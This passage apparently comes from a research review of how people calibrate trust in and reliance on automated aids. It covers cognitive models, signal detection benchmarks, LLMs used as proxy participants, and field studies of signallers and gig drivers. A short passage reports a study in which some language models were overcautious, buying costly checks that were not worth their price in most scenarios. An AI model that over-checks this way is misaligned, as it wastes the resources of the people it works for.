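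The temperature strongly affects the estimates. At 0.35, the same five experiences would give estimates of 0.45 and 0.94. A researcher who chose the temperature to suit the data could therefore fit either a learner whose estimates change little with each experience or one whose estimates change sharply. For this reason, a model is more convincing if it keeps values already established in other tasks.

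### Searching with a fallible assistant

*Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) presents an ACT-R model of a task in which people search aerial images for a red circle. They choose between a fast assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time and a slower but infallible commander. The human data came from 16 people, who each did 143 searches in each of four conditions, which displayed the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors, both as text, or both as a graphic. Lebiere and colleagues then used the model for further simulations.

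The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. A person could in principle have predicted every failure, but only if they saw both the age of the data and the number of sensors.

The model starts with three invented memories: a quick search with the assistant under the best cues, a slow search with the assistant under the worst cues, and a medium-length search with the commander. On each trial, it blends its memories to predict how long the search would take with each helper, then picks the helper with the shorter predicted time. If it picks the assistant, it blends its memories again to predict whether the pointer will be right, and follows the pointer only if the prediction is yes. It then stores what happened. No part of the model represents trust. Blaha and colleagues wanted to know whether calibration would emerge from memory and choice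 alone, and they left all the constants at their usual values.

Blaha and colleagues compared the model with people by measuring how often the assistant was reliable when it was chosen, and how often it would have failed when the commander was chosen. On the first measure, the model came close to people's average in every condition. On the second, it matched people at about 81 per cent when both facts were shown, but reached only about 48 per cent when one fact was shown, well below people's score. The researchers suggest that people carried over what they had learned from one condition to another, which the model could not do.

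The first measure is not very demanding. Choosing between the helpers at random would score 70 per cent, because the assistant was right that often, and the model scored only 77 to 82 per cent. The model fell short on the second measure, which better distinguishes good models from poor ones because random choice would score only 30 per cent.

At the end of each condition, people estimated how often the assistant had been right. The model's estimate was the blended value it computed without any particular cues.

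| Information on display | People's mean estimate | Model's mean estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% | 70% |

The model's averages are close to the human averages, but it did not reproduce the main pattern in the human answers, which were about 6 or 7 points higher with two facts than with one. The model's answers rose by only 2 points. In three of the four conditions, they also varied less between runs than people's did between individuals, as expected, because every run used identical settings and people differ.

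### Overestimation from selective use

These people overestimated the assistant even though they could see it fail, which conflicts with the usual finding that people with feedback underestimate an aid. With only 16 people, chance could explain a gap of 4 or 5 points, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 and 12.

Selective use is a plausible reason for the overestimate. In 100 searches, the assistant would be right on 70 and wrong on 30. If a person used the cues to avoid half of the bad ones, they would follow the assistant on all 70 good searches and 15 bad ones. The assistant would then be right on 70 of those 85 searches, or 82 per cent. An estimate of 82 per cent would match the person's experience but count as a 12-point overestimate against the overall rate of 70 per cent. Lebiere and colleagues note that the model's estimates are roughly in line with the assistant's success rate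 on the trials where the model chose it.

If this explanation is right, better cues should raise people's estimates even when the aid has not improved, because the cues help people use it at the right moments. The human answers fit this pattern. An experimenter could test the explanation by showing one group the assistant's result on every trial, including trials where people chose the commander. If selective use causes the overestimation, it should disappear in that group.

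Selective use can also have the opposite effect and keep an estimate low, because a person who stops using an aid after some early failures gets no chance to see it do well. The vessel experiments prevented both effects by showing every recommendation and its result.

The memory model has almost no bias if a person uses the aid every time, the aid's accuracy stays constant and the starting memories have faded. The blended value then averages out at the true accuracy, regardless of how much weight recent cases get relative to old ones. So the model doesn't explain why people in such experiments often underestimate the aid's accuracy. It also doesn't explain why people overestimate chatbots, unless it includes an assumption about unchecked answers. People might store an answer as a success if nothing seems wrong with it. A user who noticed only 10 of a chatbot's 30 errors in 100 answers would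 then remember it as right 90 per cent of the time. None of these researchers built that assumption into a model.

### Predictions without participants

Lebiere and colleagues used the model to study how an attacker could damage trust in the assistant. They simulated sabotage that lowered the assistant's reliability from 70 to about 63 per cent and varied when the extra failures occurred.

The model turned to the commander on 8 to 12 per cent more of the trials when the extra failures fell at random, and on a further 7 to 9 per cent when the same number of failures came in the first third of the session. Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones. On this account, early failures had a larger effect because the model had few good memories to offset them.

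Making the commander unreliable early on also changed the model's choices. The model kept using the assistant on trials where the assistant was bound to fail. When only the age of the data was displayed, the commander's share of choices fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

The model's estimates of the assistant's accuracy changed differently from its choices. In the text, Lebiere and colleagues say that early failures lowered the estimates, but their table shows them slightly higher than without sabotage in all four conditions (81 to 83 per cent). The table could be right, because the model used the assistant less after the early failures, and the assistant was right slightly more often when the model did use it.

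Another set of simulations switched between displaying one fact and two partway through. A model that went from one fact to two did somewhat worse at first after the switch than a model that had seen both from the beginning, because its older memories still influenced it. A model that went from two facts to one made better use of the commander than a model that had only ever seen one. A training department could therefore start operators on the fuller display.

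Lebiere and colleagues did not test any of this on people, and they present the simulations as an inexpensive way to decide which experiments to run. The training advice deserves particular caution because it depends on how memories carry over between displays, which Blaha and colleagues suspected the original model got wrong.

### Rewards instead of memories

ACT-R can also learn without recalling particular events. In *utility learning*, each rule has a number that reflects the rewards it has led to, and the model usually applies the rule with the highest number. Morita and colleagues' formula for updating this number is again the delta rule, applied to the value of an action instead of a belief about an aid.

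Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, used this mechanism to model how 60 students responded to alarms. The students operated a simulated mining drill by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, which earned three minerals a second. In a second window, hidden behind the first, a cart sometimes turned red to show that it was ready. Pressing a key while the cart was red earned 100 minerals, and pressing it while the cart was blue lost 50. A chime signalled, imperfectly, that the cart was ready.

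Each student worked with one of four chimes. All had a d′ of about 2.32, like the parcel program at the start, but their cutoffs differed.

| Chime sounds when the cart is ready | Chime sounds when it is not |
|---|---|
| 91% | 15% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 67% | 3% |

Students who heard more chimes checked the cart more often after a chime. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they checked without a chime or in their reaction times. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that students attended only to the alarm rate, not to the kinds of errors the aid made.

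The model chooses between waiting for the chime and checking unprompted. Whenever it finds a ready cart, the rules that led to it gain utility, and the most recently used rules gain the most. The model's fit to the students had an R² of 0.98 for checks after a chime and 0.79 for unprompted checks. An R² of 1 would mean that it reproduced the differences between groups exactly.

These figures are weaker evidence for the model than they appear. Students responded to about 97 per cent of chimes in every group, so the number of prompted checks necessarily rose with the number of chimes. Any model that answers nearly every chime would reproduce this pattern. The lower figure describes differences between groups that may be due to chance.

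The task also gave students little reason to treat the four chimes differently. If a check took two seconds, the student lost about 6 minerals of drilling and could earn 100, so checking was worthwhile whenever the cart had more than a 6 per cent chance of being ready. Every chime was right more than half the time, so a student who knew all four error rates would have answered every chime, as would a student who had noticed no difference between them. Zuniga and colleagues suspect that the small loss from checking explains the result, and they planned to increase it.

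They did not ask students how accurate the chime was, and the model contains no explicit estimate of its accuracy to compare with an answer. One could be calculated from the model's utilities. If a ready cart is worth 10 and a false alarm 0, and we ignore the discount for delay, the utility of answering a chime that is right two times in three settles at around 6.7. Dividing by 10 gives the share of chimes that are right. This is an unbiased estimate of one of the aid's accuracies, so a model like this would not predict overestimation either. It would also provide no estimate of how far to trust the chime's silence.

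### When the standard mechanisms fail

Morita and colleagues applied utility learning to a more demanding task. Their model steers a small vehicle along a winding line that scrolls down a screen, either by using arrow keys or by switching to an automatic mode. Some steering commands fail in both modes. The researchers combined five success rates for each mode, from 30 to 70 per cent, and compared the model with 63 people who spent 40 seconds on each of the 25 combinations.

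With ACT-R's standard learning, the model used the automatic mode more when that mode performed better, regardless of how well manual control worked. Morita and colleagues give two reasons. Pressing keys takes time, so the model completed fewer cycles in manual mode and received fewer rewards there. Its switching also depended on the current mode's performance, and it stored no record of how the other mode had performed.

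The first of two additions scales each reward to the time or distance covered since the last reward. The second is a gate that keeps a value for each mode, corresponding to trust in the automation and confidence in one's own steering. It permits a switch only if the other mode's value is at least as high as the current mode's.

| Behaviour | R², standard learning | R², both additions |
|---|---|---|
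| Time spent on the line | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Share of time in automatic mode | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Number of switches between modes | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Even the improved model switched more often than people did. Its success is also weaker evidence for the architecture than a good fit with the standard parts would have been, because the best of four versions will tend to look good on the data used to compare them. The improved version has not yet been tested on a new task. Still, the standard version's failure revealed that a person needs to remember how the unused mode performed. A curve fitted to the share of time in automatic mode could have matched the human data without revealing this.

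### Models that represent the form of a cue

Neither the search model nor the chime model represents a cue's form in any detail. The search model receives "15 hours" and "two sensors" as numbers, whether people would read them in a sentence or work them out from the brightness of circles. People averaged 82 per cent with text and 80 per cent with graphics, which is consistent with treating the two formats alike, but the model would make the same prediction for an unreadable display. The chime model represents the sound only as present or absent.

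Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built an instance-based model in which the form of an explanation matters. They studied how people predict the output of an AI that uses five attributes to sort cases into two classes, such as better and worse wines. Some people saw only the attributes, some also saw bars showing how much each attribute influenced the AI's output, and others saw bars that also showed the direction of that influence.

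Twenty students first thought aloud while doing the task. Without an explanation, they used only a few attributes that seemed to matter. With importance bars, some recalled earlier cases that were similar on the attributes with the longest bars. Others guessed each bar's direction from memory and then added up the bars. A third group learned patterns in the bars alone, which is flawed because an attribute's importance depends on its value. With directional bars, everyone added up the bars or compared the largest ones. Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a version of the memory model that stores and compares different parts of the display.

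The models fitted the decisions of a later group of participants better than standard machine-learning imitations of users did. They show how a theory of cue form might work, with the display changing which features people store and therefore which past cases they recall. But the models predict what output people expect from the AI, not how likely people think that output is to be correct. Someone can predict the AI's output well and still badly misjudge its accuracy.

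### Language models as simulated participants

A language model can take as input the same sentence a human participant reads, so it needs no special code to represent the wording. If it responded as people do, a company could test dozens of ways to phrase uncertainty without recruiting participants.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, checked this against Rel-A.I., a study by Zhou and colleagues. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer, with strong, moderate or weak wording such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. Wang and Hu gave several open language models the same questions, which came from five subject areas. The table shows averages across those areas for people and for two of the larger models.

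| Wording | People who relied | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak | 9% | 11% | 0.3% |

Both models put the three kinds of wording in the right order but greatly understated the effect. From weak to strong wording, people's reliance rose by 77 points, while the models' rose by 32 and 35. Across the 15 combinations of subject and wording, Mistral Small's rate differed from the human rate by 22.5 points on average, not much better than the 27.2 points from using the overall human average every time.

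When the wording was strong, Qwen 72B relied on the agent 63 per cent of the time in abstract algebra but 2 per cent in law, while people relied on it 87 per cent of the time in algebra and 83 per cent in law. Another model, Phi 3.5, relied on the agent in nearly every case. Having it play different kinds of user from descriptions cut its average error from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but made the way its reliance varied by subject less like people's.

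Wang and Hu could compare their results only with published averages, and they had to guess which wording went with which question. They tested models from 2024, none of them frontier models. Today's best models might imitate people much better, though skill at a task does not guarantee a good imitation of people who lack that skill.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) shows that a strong model can manage its own reliance well. Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 scenarios with unreliable partners. Each scenario required three decisions about whether to delegate, check, help or take over. Because they specified every cost and probability, they could calculate the best action at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it at all three steps in 97 per cent of scenarios. Others were overcautious. In 32 scenarios where a test cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29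 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

Chu and Huang did not ask the models to imitate people and had no human comparison group, so their results do not show which model is most like a person. GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost perfectly, so it would be a poor substitute for the people in the aerial search task, who could have predicted every failure from two facts on the screen but often did not.

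## Experiments comparing use of an aid with the best possible use

Researchers can calculate the best score a person and an aid could reach together if they know how accurate each is alone and how common signals are. They can then grade the person's use of the aid by comparing the actual score with the best possible one, much as Chu and Huang graded language models. The comparison tests a common assumption in research on calibration, that people with more accurate beliefs about an aid would make better decisions with it.

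### The contingent cutoff model

For aids that give yes-or-no cues, the usual standard is the *contingent cutoff model*, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. In this model, a person examines each case, judges how much it looks like a signal, and compares that judgment with a cutoff. The aid's cue moves the cutoff, so the person accepts weaker evidence of a signal after an alarm and requires stronger evidence after silence.

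*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas for the ideal cutoffs. They become simple if signals make up half of all cases, both kinds of error cost the same, and the aid is equally accurate with and without a signal:

ideal shift = ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′

Here *r* is the chance that the cue is right, d′ is the person's own sensitivity, and the shift is measured in standard deviations of the person's evidence. The best shift is larger when the cue is more reliable and smaller when the person is more sensitive.

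Take a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84 per cent of the time alone, and an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.93/0.07 is 2.59, so the ideal shift is 1.29. When there is a signal and the aid has caught it, the person also reports it with probability Φ(1 + 1.29), or 98.9 per cent. When the aid has missed it, the person still reports it with probability Φ(1 − 1.29), or 38.5 per cent. Cases without a signal give the same figures, so:

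accuracy of the pair = 0.93 × 0.989 + 0.07 × 0.385 = 0.947

The next table applies the same calculation to people who shift their cutoff less than they should. It covers 1,000 cases, and the aid is right on 930 of them and wrong on 70.

| What the person does | Right cues overruled | Wrong cues overruled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 148 | 59 | 84.1% |
| Shifts half as far as the ideal | 46 | 45 | 92.8% |
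| Shifts by the ideal amount | 10 | 27 | 94.7% |
| Copies the aid every time | 0 | 0 | 93.0% |

The ideal user goes against the aid in fewer than 4 per cent of cases and gains less than two points over someone who copies the aid without looking at the evidence. A person who shifts half as far as the ideal user gains almost nine points over working alone, but would do very slightly better by copying the aid.

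The ideal user also accepts 43 of the aid's 70 errors. *Modelling Human Use of Automated Advice* points out that the usual definitions count accepting a wrong recommendation as misuse, even when following the aid was the best policy.

The calculation assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the person can correct fewer of the aid's mistakes, and the best possible score is lower.

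### How far people fall short

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments with 113 people, using the same kind of blue and orange dot images as in their later work on cue formats. They told participants that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, let them practise with and without it, and showed them after each image whether their answer was correct. Each person then judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid.

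The participants closely resembled the person in the worked example. They averaged 84 or 85 per cent correct alone and about 90 per cent with the aid. Copying the aid would have brought them to 93 per cent, and ideal use to about 95.

To find out how participants were using the aid, Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ each participant would have reached with various strategies. The table compares participants' actual d′ with some of these predictions across all three experiments.

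| Strategy | Participants' d′ compared with the strategy |
|---|---|
| Weigh the strength of the aid's evidence ideally against one's own | 1.00 lower |
| Shift the cutoff ideally after a yes-or-no cue | 0.69 lower |
| Leave every decision to whichever is better, person or aid | 0.29 lower |
| Defer to the aid at random on 93 per cent of cases | 0.11 lower |
| Toss a coin whenever person and aid disagree | 0.27 higher |

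Deferring to the aid at random on 93 per cent of cases came closest, but people were evidently not using this strategy, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than they would have if they were. They seem to have followed the aid less often and been somewhat better at choosing when to overrule it.

Bartlett and McCarley then fitted a version of the contingent cutoff model in which each person's shifts could be any size. The average shift was between 0.5 and 0.6, while the ideal was 1.19. Another model, in which people who disagree with the aid defer to it at random, each at their own rate, fitted equally well, but only if those rates were spread evenly from never deferring to always deferring. Bartlett and McCarley found that implausible.

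The two models differ in which recommendations people reject. Someone with a shifted cutoff overrules the aid when their own impression is strong, whereas someone who defers at random is equally likely to overrule it however strong their impression is. A shifted cutoff can make the pair more accurate than the better of the two alone, but random deference cannot, because it produces an average of the person's accuracy and the aid's.

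Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tried to separate the two models by varying how hard the task was. In two experiments, participants read numerical measurements and judged whether they came from a signal or from noise. The average readings for signal and noise differed between groups, which made the task easier for some than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which people sometimes shift their cutoff too little and at other times simply defer to the aid, so they apparently waste its information in more than one way.

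People may use aids less efficiently in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* reports three experiments on simulated baggage screening, again with a 93 per cent reliable aid. Performance came closest to the coin-toss strategy, well below what people had achieved with coloured dots. It remained at that level when the experimenters changed the timing of the aid's advice, how common targets were and how much people knew about what to look for.

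### Better aids and harder tasks

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. Only the 85 and 96 per cent aids improved people's performance. But people came closest to the best possible use of the aid with the 60 per cent one, and fell further short as the aid improved.

For a person who is right 84 per cent of the time alone, ideal use of an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time raises accuracy by only half a point, so ignoring that aid is already close to ideal. Ignoring a 96 per cent aid would leave the same person more than 12 points below ideal. As Bartlett explains in the thesis that includes this work, people's use of the poor aid approached the ideal because ideal use of such an aid is close to ignoring it. Their near-perfect score with the poor aid is therefore no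 evidence that they had judged it well.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. The 127 participants, who got different combinations of the two, did a signal detection task with and without the aid. Their use of the aid fell short of the ideal in every condition, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and this substantially reduced their accuracy. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that people don't increase their dependence enough when an aid gets better or a task gets harder.

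The contingent cutoff model shows how much that failure can hurt performance. One example is a person who always shifts their cutoff by 0.6, roughly the average in the 2017 experiments, regardless of the aid or the task.

| Person alone | Aid alone | Ideal shift | Ideal accuracy | Accuracy with a shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 85% | 0.87 | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| 84% | 96% | 1.59 | 96.6% | 93.4% |
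| 69% | 85% | 1.73 | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| 69% | 96% | 3.18 | 96.0% | 84.8% |

A user with the same habit loses half a point in the top row and 11 points in the bottom row. When the task is hard and the aid is excellent, the ideal user in effect copies the aid, and a person who keeps weighing the evidence loses most of the benefit.

People can adjust to difficulty when they meet easy and hard cases side by side. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave students an algorithm that was right 70 per cent of the time and told them so. The students judged either mammograms or the direction of moving dots. Working alone, they typically got about 95 per cent of the easy dot displays right and about 52 per cent of the hard ones. The best plan was therefore to ignore the algorithm on the easy displays and follow it on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, that plan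 would get about 82.5 per cent right, compared with about 73.5 per cent for working alone and 70 per cent for always following the algorithm.

Students used the algorithm selectively in this way. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the students being able to compare the algorithm's stated accuracy directly with their own performance, on which the experimenters gave them feedback. In Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues' experiment, each person worked at a single level of difficulty, so they had no easier or harder version to compare it with. That may be why difficulty helped people decide when to use the aid in the first study but misled them in the second. Another possible reason is that the gap between the students' skill and the algorithm's was unusually obvious on hard displays.

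### Wrong beliefs or a poor strategy?

The shift may be smaller than ideal because people underestimate the aid, overestimate themselves, or hold reasonable beliefs about both but combine the aid's advice with their own judgment badly. The formula for the ideal shift can be used to calculate how wrong their beliefs would have to be to explain the shortfall.

For the person with a d′ of 2 and the 93 per cent aid, a shift half the ideal size would be correct if the aid were right only 78 per cent of the time, or if the person had a d′ of 4 and so was right 98 per cent of the time alone. People who had read that the aid was 93 per cent accurate and who saw the result of every trial are unlikely to have believed either of these things. But smaller errors about both the aid and themselves could have the same effect. Someone who put the aid at 85 per cent and themselves at 91 would also shift half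 as far as they should, and errors of 7 or 8 points are not unusual. Bartlett and McCarley's experiments measured decisions, so they can't rule this out.

People move their cutoffs too little even in tasks with no aid, which is one reason to suspect strategy. When experimenters change how common signals are or the penalty for each error, people adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this *sluggish beta*, after the symbol for the cutoff. Bartlett and McCarley note that the overly small shifts people make after an aid's cue fit the same pattern. If the two share a cause, it is a general habit in weighing evidence and has little to do with distrust of machines.

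Bartlett and McCarley's participants also disregarded information about how likely each verdict was to be correct. The instructions explained that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, yet people did no better with graded verdicts than with ungraded ones. Adding a points score did not reliably help either. The researchers suspect that people were saving effort.

Face-matching experiments provide the missing estimates. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people online whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a simulated facial recognition system that was right on 38 of them. Participants had read that the system was 95 per cent accurate. They never learned whether an answer was right, except in three worked examples. The estimates below were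 collected between the two halves.

| | Mean estimate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 88% | 95% |
| The participant alone | 64% | 82% |
| The participant with the system | 81.5% | 91% |

People underestimated the system by 7 points on average, but a minority with very low estimates pulled the mean down. The median estimate was exactly 95, so at least half gave the stated figure or a higher one. People underestimated themselves by 18 points, the opposite of what the second explanation requires.

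These beliefs can't explain what people did. Someone who thought the system was right 88 per cent of the time and they were right 64 per cent of the time should have accepted nearly every recommendation. They would then have scored about 95 per cent, but the average score was 91 per cent. Judging by the published averages, a typical participant overruled between two and three of the system's 38 right answers and corrected about one of its two errors.

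Most participants expected this, since 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95 per cent with the system's help. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would reject correct decisions. Another possibility is that people doubt their general skill with faces but still feel sure about a particular pair. Asking participants for a probability on each pair, before and after they see the recommendation, would reveal this kind of overconfidence, which an overall estimate misses.

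People who rated the system further above themselves removed a larger share of their original errors (a rank correlation of 0.27), and an earlier set of 101 participants showed a similar relationship (0.23). Both correlations are weak, and the beliefs were not randomly assigned. On the two pairs where the system was wrong, people who said they trusted it did worse, getting 1.06 right on average, compared with 1.33 for those who did not.

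Participants differed widely. Fifteen scored 100 per cent with the system, but only about three would be expected to if everyone had the same average chances of accepting a right answer and correcting a wrong one. Those who did at least as well as the system were better than the rest at matching faces without it, by 86 to 79 per cent, but that advantage is too small to explain a perfect score. Some people seem to combine their own judgement with the system's answers better than others do, though the experiment does not show how.

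### Adviser or trigger

The contingent cutoff model describes only which answer people give. *Evidence accumulation* models also describe how people arrive at that answer over time. In these models, each possible answer has a counter that rises as the person examines the case, and the person chooses the answer whose counter reaches its threshold first.

Advice can change how much the evidence on the screen adds to each counter, in which case the person still has to look at the screen before deciding. It can also fill a counter directly, so that the person may decide before examining the case properly.

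Suppose each answer has a counter, and a person chooses the answer whose counter reaches 100 points first. The evidence adds 10 points a second to the right counter and 6 to the wrong one, so without advice the person chooses the right answer after 10 seconds. Now suppose the aid recommends the wrong answer. If the advice adds 5 points a second to the wrong counter, that counter fills in 9.1 seconds and the person makes a mistake. If the advice only slows the right counter to 7 points a second, the person still chooses the right answer, but after 14.3 seconds. Researchers can therefore use people's choices and response times together to estimate how advice works.

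In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) fitted such a model to data from a simulated air traffic control task, in which participants judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. The aid was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Participants were more accurate than they were unaided when the aid's advice was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Both effects were larger with the more reliable aid. When participants answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did unaided.

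According to the model, people treated the 75 per cent aid mainly as an adviser, whereas the advice of the 95 per cent aid also fed the counters directly, bypassing the evidence. The aid's reliability therefore affected how people decided as well as how often they agreed with it. People with stronger direct input reported more trust in the aid. This is a correlation between people, and it could arise because those who let the aid decide for them come to report trusting it.

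Direct input can be reasonable when an aid is much better than the person, because the ideal user then hardly needs to examine the aircraft. It becomes dangerous if the aid's accuracy drops without warning, because a person who decides before examining the aircraft has little chance of noticing the drop.

### From belief to behaviour

People's beliefs and attitudes about an aid seem to only partly determine how they use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in an aid and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. They also reviewed experiments that manipulated reliability, and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence when an aid got better.

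Trust may still affect use despite the low correlation, because two people with equal trust in an aid may differ in how good they are at the task, and the better one should depend on it less. The second finding is harder to dismiss, though it compares points on a rating scale with percentages of decisions. It fits well with the benchmarking experiments. People notice and report that an aid is better, but they change their decisions too little.

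Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, appear to have found the reverse. They used Rittenberg and colleagues' task, in which an aid gradually improves or declines and participants get no feedback, but had participants answer before seeing the aid's recommendation and then let them switch. They measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. Among the 80 participants analysed, trust stayed flat in both groups, while dependence tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the declining one. The difference between the two trends was statistically reliable, but neither trend was reliable alone.

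This result has a simpler explanation than unconscious calibration, in which behaviour follows a change that people do not report. As an aid improves, more of its disagreements with a person fall on cases that the person got wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose that someone is right 65 per cent of the time and switches in 30 per cent of disagreements when their first answer was right and 50 per cent when it was wrong. With an aid that guesses, this person switches in 37 per cent of disagreements. With a perfect aid, the person is wrong in every disagreement, so the rate is 50 per cent. That rise, of between two and three points per block, is about the size of the trends in the experiment, and people need not be aware of the aid's accuracy for it to occur. Comparing switches from right and wrong first answers separately would show which explanation is right.

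Final accuracy was also higher with more reliable aids, but this would happen even if people switched to the aid's answer at the same rate regardless of its reliability, because switching to a more reliable aid's answer is more often an improvement.

Belief and behaviour were more strongly linked in Biswas and colleagues' experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions. People were more likely to delegate the next question to the AI when their latest estimate of its accuracy was higher, and less likely when they were more confident in their own ability. Each factor had an effect when the analysis held the other constant.

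People clearly delegated more often when they thought the AI was more likely to be right, but the increase was gradual. The estimated coefficients imply that someone who delegates half the time when they think the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being right would delegate 68 per cent of the time when they think it has a 90 per cent chance, if their confidence in themselves stayed the same. An ideal user would always answer alone when their own chance of being right was higher and always delegate when the AI's was higher.

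Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy mattered most on the grammar questions, where the AI was right only 30 per cent of the time. Participants had to judge whether a sentence was correct, so guessing would have beaten the AI, and a better estimate could keep a person from delegating to it. On the picture questions, where the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, people often delegated anyway and their estimates made less difference. The analysis pools differences between people with changes within each person, and the estimates were not randomly assigned, so some of the association may reflect a general liking for AI. People more inclined to trust automation did begin with higher estimates.

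According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Merritt and colleagues examined how closely people's trust in an aid and their perception of its reliability followed changes in its accuracy. They found no evidence that this calibration predicted performance or the ability to spot the aid's failures.

Such a result is less surprising given how little a wrong belief about the aid can reduce accuracy. If the person with a d′ of 2 believes that the 93 per cent aid is right only 85 per cent of the time, but otherwise uses it perfectly, accuracy falls from 94.7 to 94.0 per cent. Believing 75 per cent lowers it to 92.1, and believing 99 per cent lowers it to 93.6. Moderate errors of belief have small effects in this task because the ideal user agrees with the aid on most cases across a wide range of beliefs about its accuracy. An experiment would need many people to detect a loss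 of less than one percentage point. Errors reduce accuracy more when they reverse the choice between using an aid and ignoring it, as with the grammar questions.

Telling people how likely an aid is to be right seems to help mainly by saving them time. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were right, and that the same was true of silences. In Schuler's own experiments, people used an aid to detect threats while doing a tracking task. With feedback after every trial, they moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best, accepting a few more detection errors so that they could give more attention to tracking. People told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted only slightly faster than people who had to find out for themselves.

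## Studies of professionals and of tools in daily work

Most people in the experiments above were students or online recruits who had used the aid for only an hour or two and risked little by misjudging it. A railway signaller or a radiologist has years of training, faces real consequences and may use the same system every day. Laboratory findings may not apply to these professionals, who are hard to study because usually nobody records how often an aid was right at work. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether users overestimate the aid.

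### Railway signallers

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British signallers at work in four control centres. All had used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers can switch it off, but more often they block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer noted what each signaller was doing. The signallers then rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as "I trust ARS".

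Signallers with near-identical traffic behaved very differently. Across all sessions, signallers spent 1 to 19 per cent of their time intervening and 4 to 66 per cent on things other than signalling. Balfe and colleagues ranked each signaller against the others observed at the same workstation. The eight who intervened least reported more trust in ARS than the five who intervened most, and were more likely to say they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ reliably. Balfe and colleagues suggest that in real safety-critical systems, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence.

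The comparison doesn't establish that. Laboratory experiments can show that reliability affects trust because the experimenter varies reliability. These signallers all used the same kind of system and all agreed that it performs well in normal conditions, so their answers on that point can't distinguish those who intervene from those who don't. The signallers also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it by asking them which route ARS would set next. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it does not show which route it will set. Some of the answers may express only a general liking for the system.

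Balfe and colleagues compared responses to 19 statements across three kinds of activity and found nine significant differences in 57 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. Some of the differences are probably real, but it is unclear whether signallers who understand ARS leave it alone or those who leave it alone learn how it behaves. How much a signaller intervenes can also vary between days. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other, though both days ran smoothly.

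Balfe and colleagues count signallers' interventions as disuse of automatic route setting (ARS). However, they had no record of how often ARS chose the best route, so they could not measure calibration. Most signallers thought ARS was less competent than they were, and they strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. If the signallers were right, some of those who intervened often may have been using ARS very well.

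### Gig drivers

People who drive for apps such as Uber and DoorDash can compare a forecast of their earnings with what they earned the same day. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen and Sadeh (2025) gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended which hours to work and forecast the pay. The drivers could use it for seven days within two weeks. After each day's work, they reported whether their earnings roughly matched the forecast, answered three questions about trust, and said whether they would rely on the tool more, less or about the same the next day.

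Each driver saw one of four displays.

| Display | Trust before first day of use (1 to 5) | Drivers who completed all seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings, by week and hour | 3.34 | 6 of 13 |
| Average earnings, by day and hour | 3.63 | 10 of 14 |
| Averages with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure | 4.18 | 7 of 12 |
| The same range, with hedged wording | 3.37 | 11 of 12 |

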